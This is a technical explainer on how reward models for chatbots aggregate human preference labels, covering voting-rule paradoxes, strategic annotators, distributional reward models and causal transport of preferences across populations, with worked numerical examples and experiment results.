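This example assumes that people always choose what they prefer. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula instead, people with weak preferences choose less consistently, so the labels contain some information about how strong preferences are. The 80% would then choose the answer without the grant only 73% of the time, and its overall share would fall to about 58%. If they preferred it by only 0.2 units, its share would be 44% and it would lose. Noise therefore helps minorities with strong preferences, but only to a limited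 extent, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. Even with noisy choices, the offensive answer wins despite having the lower average utility.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this can lower average utility. Halpern and colleagues summarise the results for utilities between 0 and 1, where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. When β is large, the best answer can have at least about β times the average utility of the one standard fitting favours. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about β/2. These are worst cases, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

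Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single preference model still ranks answers by average utility if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, under a mild extra condition. Lapses of attention may roughly fit this description, but income in the grant example doesn't, because it affects how people value an answer that mentions the grant much more than how they value other answers.

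### When a third answer changes the winner

The result also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose a chatbot gives a joking, a plain and a formal answer to the same prompt, and 60% of annotators rank them joking, plain, formal from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them plain, formal, joking. If annotators judge all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for the plain answer, 1.24 for the joking one and 0 for the formal one.

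| Pair | Actual share choosing the first answer | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Joking or plain | 60% | 42% |
| Joking or formal | 60% | 78% |
| Plain or formal | 100% | 82% |

The plain answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the joking answer and all of those with the formal one, so its Borda count is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the joking answer and 0.2 for the formal one. But if the developer removes the formal answer, the joking one beats the plain one by 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example, in which three out of five people like blue best but red gets the highest count.

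The Borda winner doesn't necessarily have the highest average utility either. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which one option beats each of the others by majority vote and has an average utility of 6, against 2.8 and 2 for the others, but comes second by Borda count.

In RLHF, people compare whatever answers the language model happened to write, whereas an election gives every voter the same candidates. According to the weighted version of the theorem, the plain answer comes first only if the formal one makes up more than a fifth of the answers compared. If a newer language model rarely wrote formal answers, the same annotators with the same preferences would produce a reward model that favours jokes. Paraphrases can have the opposite effect, since every extra copy of the formal answer is another answer that the plain one always beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction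 that gives less weight to answers that are close to others, but it requires someone to decide what counts as close.

Which answer ranks first also depends on the mix of people. If the share who like jokes best rises from 60% to 70%, the joking answer's Borda count rises to 0.7 and the plain answer's falls to 0.65. The joking answer overtakes the plain one when that share passes two-thirds. A developer could reweight the labels to match a different group of users, but only after working out which annotators resemble which users.

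### Is Borda count an acceptable compromise?

Choosing the plain answer isn't obviously a mistake. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank the joking one last. If each step up a person's ranking is worth one unit, the plain answer has an average utility of 1.4 and the joking one 1.2.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a general argument of this kind for Borda count. Arrow's impossibility theorem includes a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Maskin thinks this is too strict, because where people place a third option can show how strongly they prefer one of the two to the other. The people who dislike jokes put the formal answer between the plain one and the joking one, which suggests a wider gap between those two than if they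 had put the formal answer below both. Maskin's weaker condition lets society's ranking of two options also depend on how many others each person puts between them. Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several others that nearly every voting rule meets. Maskin's proof relies on a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to a finite number.

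This argument is weaker for reward models than for elections. Maskin's inference about strength of preference assumes that an observer has no prior reason to expect one option to differ from another. A language model can add several answers between two others just by paraphrasing one that already ranks between them, and that doesn't mean anyone feels more strongly. If annotators see only two answers to a prompt, no answer can rank between them, so Borda count amounts to a majority vote. The reward model can then find a compromise only by generalizing from similar answers to other prompts.

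A compromise can also be dull. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda count favours bland options everyone finds acceptable over distinctive ones some people love and others hate.

But it isn't clear that developers should maximise average utility. They would have to find out how strongly people feel, and Maskin points out that people would then have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The 20% who seem to care ten times as much may be fanatics, or they may be students who can't otherwise afford college.

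Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend standard practice in a different way. If developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model, it ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, which political theorists call the Copeland rule. The joking answer beats both of the others by 60% to 40%, so it comes first. Xiao and colleagues say the model also respects majorities in the usual case, where each pair has only one label, but these are majorities among the recorded labels. If one randomly chosen annotator compares the plain answer with the joking one, there is a 40% chance they will prefer the plain one, and the model would then learn the opposite of what most people want. Neither version helps the students who need the grant, because they are in the minority.

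### Why annotators might misreport

Borda count gives some people a reason to lie. Those who like the joking answer best already rank it first, so they can't raise it. But they can lower the plain answer by claiming to prefer the formal one to it. If a third of them do this (20% of all annotators), the plain answer's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and it ties with the joking one. If a few more join in, the joking answer wins. The students who want to hear about the grant can't do this, because they have only two answers to choose from and already vote for the one they want.

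People can benefit from lying about their preferences only if they know roughly what others prefer. A paid worker who will never use the chatbot probably has little reason to lie, but a political group or a company has more reason if the chatbot's answers are about it.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem also affects methods designed for annotators who want different things. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make the result of one such method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, this annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

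Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if a method always makes honesty the best strategy for all k annotators, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% with 100 annotators. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options.

Their own method leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates the weight each annotator gives each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The median is 3, and the annotator whose weight is 5 can't change it by pretending it is 50. With enough annotators and data, the method comes close to the best result if the chatbot can combine the features freely. That condition may not be realistic, since an answer can hardly be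 both very brief and very detailed.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, much as σ does. The other version spreads the probability over ten fixed scores. In both versions, a wide range should mean that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the answer.

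Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The models didn't receive the standard as an input, but they could infer it from the original data because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness half. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fitted reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

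| Reward model | Pairs where it prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by low-end score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
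| Ten scores, ranked by low-end score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the range of scores helped only when answers were ranked by the first percentile of that range. When they were ranked by average score, both new versions chose the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. For example, a list of tools for cutting down a stop sign had a higher average score than a refusal, but its range was wider, so its first-percentile score was lower.

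This caution suits harmful requests, since a very helpful answer may still be unacceptable. It would suit the joking answer less well, since that answer could lose because a few people hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

The method was better at detecting that the labels were mixed. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. For the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single value is hard to interpret, because 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other.

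### Why comparisons may not reveal the range

Suppose 80% of people choose a over b, and the data includes no other answers to the prompt. The bell-curve formula fits if a has a mean of 0.84, b has a mean of 0, and one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 0, but the labels don't show which is which. If a has the spread, its first percentile is 0.84 − 2.33 = −1.49, so a cautious ranking by first percentile puts b first. The same ranking puts a first if b has the spread. Comparisons with other answers to the prompt would narrow this down. Without them, the model can only estimate the spread from similar texts.

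Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons. Adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, as with Bradley–Terry scores, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change affects which answer to a prompt comes first, even in a cautious ranking. But a standard deviation of 10 may describe the same choices as a standard deviation of 1, with the means scaled to match. Each prompt could also have its own scale as well as its own offset, so a wider range on one prompt than on another doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement.

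Some disagreement doesn't appear in the labels. If some people love both answers and others hate both, but everyone slightly prefers b, everyone chooses b. The formula treats the two scores as independent, so it can fit these labels only if the scores' ranges are narrow compared with the gap between the scores.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding *anchors*, which are labels for whether a single answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. For example, if an answer has a 50% chance of being above 1, its mean is 1. If it also has an 84% chance of being above 0, then 0 is one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 1 and no other bell curve fits.

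They tested the method on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. With the HelpSteer3 dataset and a small Llama model, the ordinary bell-curve version scored 78.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while Bradley–Terry scored 79.4%. Versions with anchors scored between 79.9% and 83.8%. This fits the claim that a range adds little when comparisons alone can't determine it. However, the anchors came from another reward model or AI judges, not from people. Some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned, and the ranges may not show how much people disagree.

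Developers can also ask each person the same question several times, which shows who wavers and who doesn't. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many repeats a developer needs to rank options by average utility. Simply estimating each person's utilities and averaging them takes about four times as many repeats per person whenever the smallest difference in average utility halves. Their better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time, and they prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case. One of these methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average, however small the difference is. Existing data often have too few repeats. By January 2024, the comparison website LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer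 than three each.

These calculations assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β, so that people who care more waver less. Even then, a student who values the information about the grant at 5 units and one who values it at 10 would both choose it more than 99% of the time, so ten repeats would hardly be enough to tell them apart. People can also be consistent for other reasons, such as a habit of clicking the option on the right. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices alone can't separate how much people value an answer from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default.

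A developer who wants to know how much the grant matters to students therefore needs other evidence. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the time people take to choose may contain information about how strong their preferences are. The company could also check which students later apply for the grant.

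## When do the choices of some people predict those of others?

Most chatbot users never compare two answers for the developer, so the developer has to use other people's choices, usually between other texts, to infer what they would choose. Doctors have a similar problem when predicting how a drug will affect patients who weren't in the trial. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the statistical methods for that problem to preference data and sets out conditions under which the inference works.

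### Choices that nobody observed

In a drug trial, each patient has two *potential outcomes*: their health if they take the drug and their health if they don't. Nobody can observe both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt with two answers as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. They write L(x; y, y′) for the choice a person would make if shown prompt x with answers y and y′. It equals 1 if the person would choose y and 0 if they would choose y′, so its average over a population is the share who would choose y.

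Every combination of texts is a separate treatment here, whereas a drug trial often compares only two. With 1,000 people and 1,000 pairs of answers, there are a million potential choices. If each person judges 20 pairs, the developer observes 2% of those choices.

A potential choice is only what someone would answer if asked, whether they already had the preference or would construct it on the spot. The framework can therefore be useful whichever view of preferences is right.

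### Three conditions

*Consistency* means that when a person sees a pair, the choice they make is their potential choice for that pair. *Unconfoundedness* means that the texts people see are unrelated to the choices they would make. *Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every kind of person has some chance of judging every relevant combination of texts. If all three hold, the developer can learn the share of the whole population who would choose y from the people who happened to see the pair:

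E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | saw x, y, y′] = E[L | saw x, y, y′].

The left side is the average potential choice of everyone, including people who never saw the pair. By unconfoundedness, those who saw it would choose y as often as everyone else would, which gives the middle expression. Overlap ensures that some people saw the pair. By consistency, their recorded labels L are their potential choices, so the developer only has to count labels.

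Unconfoundedness often fails when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and so get answers full of jargon. They also like such answers more than other people do. Expertise is then a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the options a person sees and the one they choose.

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are medical experts. Experts would choose a technical answer about a drug over a plain one 90% of the time, and other people would do so 30% of the time. If the developer shows this pair of answers to randomly chosen users, 42% will choose the technical answer. But if only people who asked about the drug see the pair, and 80% of them are experts, 78% will choose the technical answer. That figure is correct for people who ask about the drug but far too high for users in general.

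The developer can correct for this by recording who is an expert and counting the two groups separately. Unconfoundedness then has to hold only within each group, which means, for example, that the experts who saw the pair choose like other experts. But the developer also needs data from both groups. If only experts ever asked about the drug, the developer could learn nothing about the 30% from their labels.

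Assigning pairs of texts to people at random makes the texts each person sees independent of who that person is. It also ensures overlap, meaning that any kind of person in the study could be shown any of its pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this the gold standard, provided the people are representative. Even then, a model that doesn't take expertise as an input would combine the preferences of experts and other users into one score.

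### From texts to features

Overlap is impossible for raw text. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones far outnumber the people who could judge them. Often no more than one person judges a given pair.

Political scientists who study how candidates' biographies affect voters can't estimate the effect of a particular biography, because each one is unique. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that researchers can estimate the effect of a property many biographies share, such as whether the candidate is a lawyer. They call the rule that turns a text into such properties a codebook function, and argue that no one codebook function is correct for every question, because different questions need different properties.

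Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take the same approach with *latent features*, the properties of a text, such as accuracy or brevity, that affect a person's choice. Some features, such as the kind of task, belong to the prompt, and others belong to the answer. *Latent sufficiency* is the condition that these features capture everything about the texts that affects people's choices. If it holds, the developer can predict choices between new texts from choices between old texts with the same features, and overlap has to hold only for combinations of features.

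This is a much weaker requirement, but it still limits how many features a developer can use. Five yes-or-no features give 32 kinds of answer and 1,024 combinations of two answers, so a million labels, spread evenly, would provide almost a thousand for each combination. Twenty such features give about a trillion combinations, so the developer also has to make assumptions about how features combine, for instance that accuracy adds as much to a long answer's score as to a short one's.

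Such assumptions can be wrong, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show with brevity. People want summaries to be brief, but usually want more detail in a story. Their formula for the reward is

R = β(z − γ)²,

where z is how brief the answer is, γ is the ideal brevity for the task, and β, which must be negative here, sets how fast the reward falls away from the ideal. Let brevity run from 0 to 10, with an ideal of 8 for summaries and 3 for stories, and let β be −0.1 for both. Now compare an answer with a brevity of 7 to one with a brevity of 3. For a summary, their rewards are −0.1 and −2.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 92% of people will choose the briefer one. For a story, the rewards are −1.6 and 0, and only 17% will.

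A developer who collected labels only on summaries and left the task out of the model would predict 92% for stories too. With equal numbers of labels on each task, the developer would predict the average, about 54%, which is wrong for both. These errors arise because the task changes which answer is better. Leaving it out would do no harm if the task only added a constant to every reward.

### Features that come together

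Some combinations of features hardly ever occur. Complete answers are rarely brief, for example, and answers to questions about work are rarely informal. If every complete answer in the data is long, nobody can tell from the labels whether people wanted completeness or length.

Weaker correlations also reduce the useful data. If two features follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the share of pairs where one answer is better on the first feature and the other is better on the second is

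1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

These are the only pairs where the predicted winner depends on how much weight each feature gets. They make up half of the data when the features are uncorrelated, but only 14% when the correlation is 0.9. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored chatbot answers, truthfulness and following instructions have a correlation of 0.63, so the formula gives 28%. A model can therefore do well on ordinary test pairs while giving the two features the wrong weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar confirmed this in an experiment.

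Adding more features to the model makes unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) describe how this happens with text in *The Confounder Trap*. A researcher might want to know whether positive reviews lead to more sales than negative ones, allowing for whether the product is a book or a film. A language model that encodes the whole review will record the product, but also the words "loved" and "hated". The encodings of positive and negative reviews then don't overlap, so the two groups can't be compared fairly.

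Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on the overlap that remains. Let R be the lowest possible error rate for predicting from the encoding whether a review is positive. Then at most a share R/α of the reviews have a probability between α and 1 − α of being positive, given their encoding. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of reviews have a probability between 10% and 90%. They propose removing the words that define the feature before the model learns to encode the rest, which made estimates more accurate in simulations. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) also proposes an encoding that discards some of the text's information. To measure the effect of jargon on people's choices, a developer could remove a list of technical terms before the model learns the encoding. This would be much harder for accuracy, because no list of words defines it.

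Developers who look for features in the labels themselves will find some that seem to matter by chance if they try enough features. Egami and colleagues recommend finding the features in one part of the data and measuring their effects in another.

### Moving to a different population

Even if the developer gets all of this right, the result describes only the population that supplied the labels. Using a relation measured in one population to predict outcomes in another is called *transport*. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce it with a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can estimate the effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by that group's share of New York's population.

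For preferences, with c standing for the kind of person, the formula is

P*(choice | texts) = Σ_c P(choice | texts, c) P*(c).

P refers to the population that supplied the labels and P* to the new one. The formula multiplies the share of each kind of person who make a choice by how common that kind of person is in the new population, then adds up the results. In the medical example, the group with 20% experts chooses the technical answer

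0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

of the time. A group with 70% experts chooses it

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%

of the time. No individual's preference has changed, but the majority now favours the technical answer. A model fitted to the first group without c would predict 42% for both.

The shares P*(c) have to describe the people who will receive the answer. If only experts ask a question, the right figure is the experts' 90%, even if experts are only 20% of all users.

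The formula requires people with the same c to choose alike in both populations:

P*(choice | texts, c) = P(choice | texts, c).

It also requires every kind of person in the new population to occur in the old one, as *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) explains for medical trials. If no experts had supplied labels, for example, we would not have the 90% that the formula needs.

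Pearl and Bareinboim use diagrams to determine which differences between populations matter. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra node marks each place where the populations may differ. The formula works if the populations differ only in how common experts are, but it fails if they differ in how experts choose. No adjustment is necessary if they differ only in which texts people would normally see and the developer assigned the texts at random when collecting the labels.

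### When c leaves something out

Suppose the expert annotators had plenty of time, but half of the expert users are doctors hurrying through a shift. These doctors choose the technical answer only 40% of the time, so expert users choose it 65% of the time on average. A group of users with 70% experts then chooses it about 55% of the time, not the predicted 72%. Adding hurry to c would fix the prediction only if some annotators were experts in a hurry.

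A developer can make a less obvious error by recording something that is only correlated with the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age in their example with language skill, which is related to age but has no effect of its own on the outcome. A New Yorker may be much younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same language skill, and so respond differently. Similarly, a developer might record whether people work in a hospital instead of whether they are medical experts.

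| | Annotators who are experts | Annotators who choose the technical answer | Users who are experts | Users who choose the technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | 80% | 78% | 40% | 54% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 36% | 10% | 36% |

If half of the users work in hospitals, the transport formula predicts that 57% of all users will choose the technical answer, but only 45% will. Most of the annotators who work in hospitals are doctors and nurses, while most of the users who work there are cleaners and clerks.

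Sometimes it is better not to adjust. If annotators and users included the same proportion of experts, and differed only in that the users included more cleaners and clerks, the annotators' overall share would hold for users, and reweighting by workplace would make it wrong. Records of where people work look the same in both cases, so the developer has to know why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

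*Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes the assumption that similar people respond alike in both populations as often strong and untestable. A developer can test it by collecting some choices from the new population, but the point of transport is to predict those choices without collecting them. A sensitivity analysis instead shows how much the conclusion would change if the assumption were wrong. If experts and others in the new population might each differ by up to 10 percentage points from their counterparts who supplied the labels, the predicted 72% becomes a range from 62% to 82%. The technical answer would lose its majority only if its overall share were more than 22 points lower than predicted, for example if experts in the new population chose it only 58% of the time and everyone else still chose it 30% of the time. Pearl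 and Bareinboim complain that researchers more often "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A sensitivity analysis lets readers see the assumption and dispute it, though the developer still has to judge whether such a difference is likely.

### Do people with the same traits respond alike?

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this assumption on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, including some on framing and moral judgement. The data covered 680 studies at 65 sites. They adjusted the effect measured at one site for another site's mix of traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, then calculated a range that should have contained the other site's result 95% of the time. The range contained it less often than that, and sometimes less often than a range calculated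 without the adjustment. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes, in which differences in people's recorded traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

These experiments measured how strongly a treatment affects people, such as how far a change of wording shifts their answers, not how people choose between chatbot answers. Still, the laboratories followed the same instructions as closely as they could, unlike annotation projects and everyday chatbot users. If a few demographic traits weren't enough under these conditions, they probably aren't enough to predict users' preferences from annotators'.

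Jin and colleagues also found that the unexplained difference between two sites was usually smaller than the difference in recorded traits, when both were measured in standard deviations. A researcher could therefore use the difference in recorded traits as a rough upper limit on the unexplained difference. But Jin and colleagues expect this to work only when populations differ in many small, accidental ways. They say it may fail when one study is on university students and another is on middle-aged people. Paid annotators and ordinary users may be a similar case, since they come to the chatbot for different reasons.

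In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used chatbot ratings from 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset to estimate each person's baseline score and how much their scores rose with a reward model's score. Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the differences between people. Only one relation remained after correction for multiple tests: gender explained 1.8% of the variation in baselines. However, baselines reflect how people use the rating scale, not which answers they prefer, since someone who adds 20 points to every answer still ranks the answers in the same order.

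In the examples above, expertise and hurry predict people's choices better than age or gender would because they directly affect which answer is more useful. But they are harder to measure, and a developer who has collected only demographic data can't add them afterwards.

### When the wording is part of the treatment

Consistency fails if a person would answer differently depending on how the developer asks. In medicine, the same problem arises when a treatment has several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within weeks and others continue for months, so a baby may not have a single weight it would reach at three months if its mother started. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that a person may then have more than one potential outcome for what researchers regard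 as a single treatment.

In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the certain option under one wording and 22% chose the equivalent option under the other. Many of them therefore probably had no single potential choice between the programmes. We can solve this by including the elicitation e in the treatment and writing L(x; y, y′, e), where e covers the wording, the order of the answers, the instructions and anything else about the task that can change the choice.

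The three conditions then apply to e as well. If every annotator sees the same wording, there is no overlap for any other wording, and the labels can't show what people would choose under it.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, extend the theory to such cases, including the effect of a chosen mix of versions. An equal mix of the two wordings in the disease problem would give an average of 47%. That figure would hold for similar people who saw the same mix, but it would be far off for people who saw only one wording. VanderWeele and Hernan also describe when researchers can safely ignore the versions. The simplest case is when all the versions have the same effect, as two fonts probably would on a choice between recipes.

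Chatbot users usually see one answer without being asked to compare it with another. A developer who meets all of the conditions therefore learns what users would choose *if they did the annotation task*. To conclude that users would be happier with the chosen answer, the developer has to assume that the task measures how happy they would be with it.

### Predicting without all of the conditions

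Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the conditions hold, the developer can learn the right shares without assuming anything about the form of people's preferences. If one fails, a stronger assumption may replace it. For example, suppose only experts judged long technical answers. If length affects everyone's scores by the same amount, the developer can estimate its effect from the experts and apply it to everyone else. Pearl and Bareinboim similarly describe their rules as a worst-case analysis, because the rules allow any variable to change the effect of any other.

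Developers can also predict how much a change to an answer will affect people's choices, which is easier than predicting the choices themselves. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) uses a weaker condition that is sufficient to predict average effects in a new population. Suppose that adding a short introduction to the technical answer raises the share of experts who choose it by 10 points in both populations, from 80% to 90% in one and from 65% to 75% in the other. The developer can then predict the improvement in the new population without knowing what share of experts there chose the answer before the change.

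Labels from several populations can help identify what belongs in c. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) presents a method for finding a set of variables whose relation to the outcome stays the same in every environment. If experts choose the technical answer 90% of the time in two populations but 65% of the time in a third, expertise alone isn't enough, and the developer should look for something else that differs, such as whether the experts were in a hurry. Suppose the developer then separates experts who had time to read from those in a hurry. If each group chooses the technical answer at the same rate in all three populations, the developer has better grounds for applying the two groups' rates to a fourth.

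Each population may include people the others lack. For example, one may contain no experts and another no one in a hurry. Pearl and Bareinboim cite a later result of theirs showing that combining sources can sometimes make transport possible when no single source is enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave the full treatment of this case for reward models to future work.

The test works only if the populations differ in the things that might affect people's choices. If the populations are nearly identical, almost any c will pass. For example, labels from paid annotators in five countries might show that nationality makes little difference to some choice. But all five groups were paid to judge answers they didn't need, so comparing them can't show whether needing the answer changes what people choose.

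## What goes wrong when people who ask different questions also want different things?

The medical experts in the earlier example ask more specialised questions than other people and like technical answers more. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices can't distinguish technical answers chosen because of the topic from those chosen because of personal taste. In an extreme case, only experts would ask specialised questions and everyone else would ask only everyday ones.

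| Share choosing the technical answer | Specialised question | Everyday question |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | No data |
| Everyone else | No data | 30% |

If the topic explains the difference, anybody who asks a specialised question will choose the technical answer 90% of the time. If taste explains it, a patient who pastes in a sentence from a hospital letter will choose the technical answer only 30% of the time. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more labels from the same source wouldn't help, because they would still include no non-experts asking specialised questions and no experts asking other questions. Recording who is an expert doesn't help either, because in these data it gives the same information as the topic.

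A reward model given only the text will predict 90% for every specialised question. That prediction is correct while only experts ask these questions, so the developer may not notice the problem until patients start asking them too.

### Helpful answers to harmful requests

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much it helps to fill in some of the missing cases. They used the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues had relabelled with GPT-3.5. Annotators who judged by helpfulness had asked for ordinary assistance, while those who judged by harmlessness had tried to provoke harmful answers. The annotator's objective therefore affected both the prompt they wrote and the answer they chose, as expertise does in the medical example. GPT-3.5's labels covered the missing combinations, such as a harmful request judged by helpfulness.

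They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half judged by each objective, and varied how often the type of prompt matched the objective. At a 50% match, the type of prompt gives no information about the objective. At 100%, there are no mismatched cases, as in Anthropic's original dataset. The models received the objective as an input but not the type of prompt, since a developer wouldn't normally have a label for that.

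All of the models started from the same *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that Llama 3 8B produces for a prompt and answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar left Llama itself unchanged and trained small networks on top of it, in three versions:

- The base model adds the objective to the embedding as one more number, and a single network turns the result into a score.
- The multihead model has an encoder, which turns the embedding into 512 new numbers without using the objective. One of two further networks, called heads, then turns these numbers into a score. There is one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
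- The adversarial model adds one more network to the multihead model. This network tries to guess the objective from the encoder's 512 numbers, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

The idea behind the third version is that an encoding from which nobody can guess the objective shouldn't contain much about the type of prompt either. The features that affect people's choices should remain, because the heads need them. Formally, training solves

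min over θ, w₀, w₁, max over φ, of L_R(θ, w₀, w₁) − λ L_adv(θ, φ).

Here θ stands for the encoder's parameters, w₀ and w₁ for those of the two heads, and φ for those of the guessing network. L_R is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, L_adv is the guessing network's loss, and λ, which was 1 in the experiment, sets how much the guessing matters. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The encoder processes both answers, and the head for the annotator's objective scores them.
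2. The guessing network estimates the probability of each objective from the same encodings.
3. The guessing network's parameters change to make its guesses better.
4. The heads change to predict the choice better. The encoder changes to predict the choice better *and* to make the guesses worse.

The last two steps can happen together because the software reverses the sign of the guessing network's training signal before passing it back to the encoder.

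The pressure to hide the type of prompt depends on how closely the type matches the objective. At an 80% match, a guessing network that could read the type would be right 80% of the time, with an average loss of about 0.50. Without that information, its loss would be 0.69. Hiding the type therefore improves the encoder's total by 0.19 per answer, and the encoder will tend to keep the information only if doing so improves the predicted choices by more than that. At a 50% match, knowing the type doesn't help the network guess the objective, so there is no pressure to hide the type.

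### What the adversarial model can and can't fix

The table shows accuracy on new comparisons. The first three columns of results are for mismatched cases, and the last is for matched ones.

| Match in training data | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
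| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With no mismatched examples in training, all three models did only slightly better than a coin toss on mismatched cases, and the adversarial model did worst. The helpfulness head had never received a harmful request in training, and hiding the prompt type can't supply the missing labels. The adversarial model did best on matched cases, so a developer who tested only on data from the original source would have picked it.

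A small number of mismatched examples helped the adversarial model a lot. The first 3,000 raised its accuracy on mismatched cases by 5.4 points, while the next 12,000 added only 4.8. The base model gained just one point from the first 3,000, so the architecture seems to matter when there is a little overlap.

At an 80% match, the adversarial model beat the base model by 4.6 points, 61.3% to 56.7%. Most of that lead did not come from handling confounding better, because the adversarial model already led by 3.7 points at a 50% match, where there was no confounding. Part of the lead may come from less overfitting, since the base model fitted its training data much more closely than new data. The comparison with the multihead model is more informative because the two models differ only in the guessing network. The adversarial model's lead over the multihead model grew from 0.8 points at a 50%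 match to 2.7 at 80%, as we'd expect if the guessing network helps to remove the confounding.

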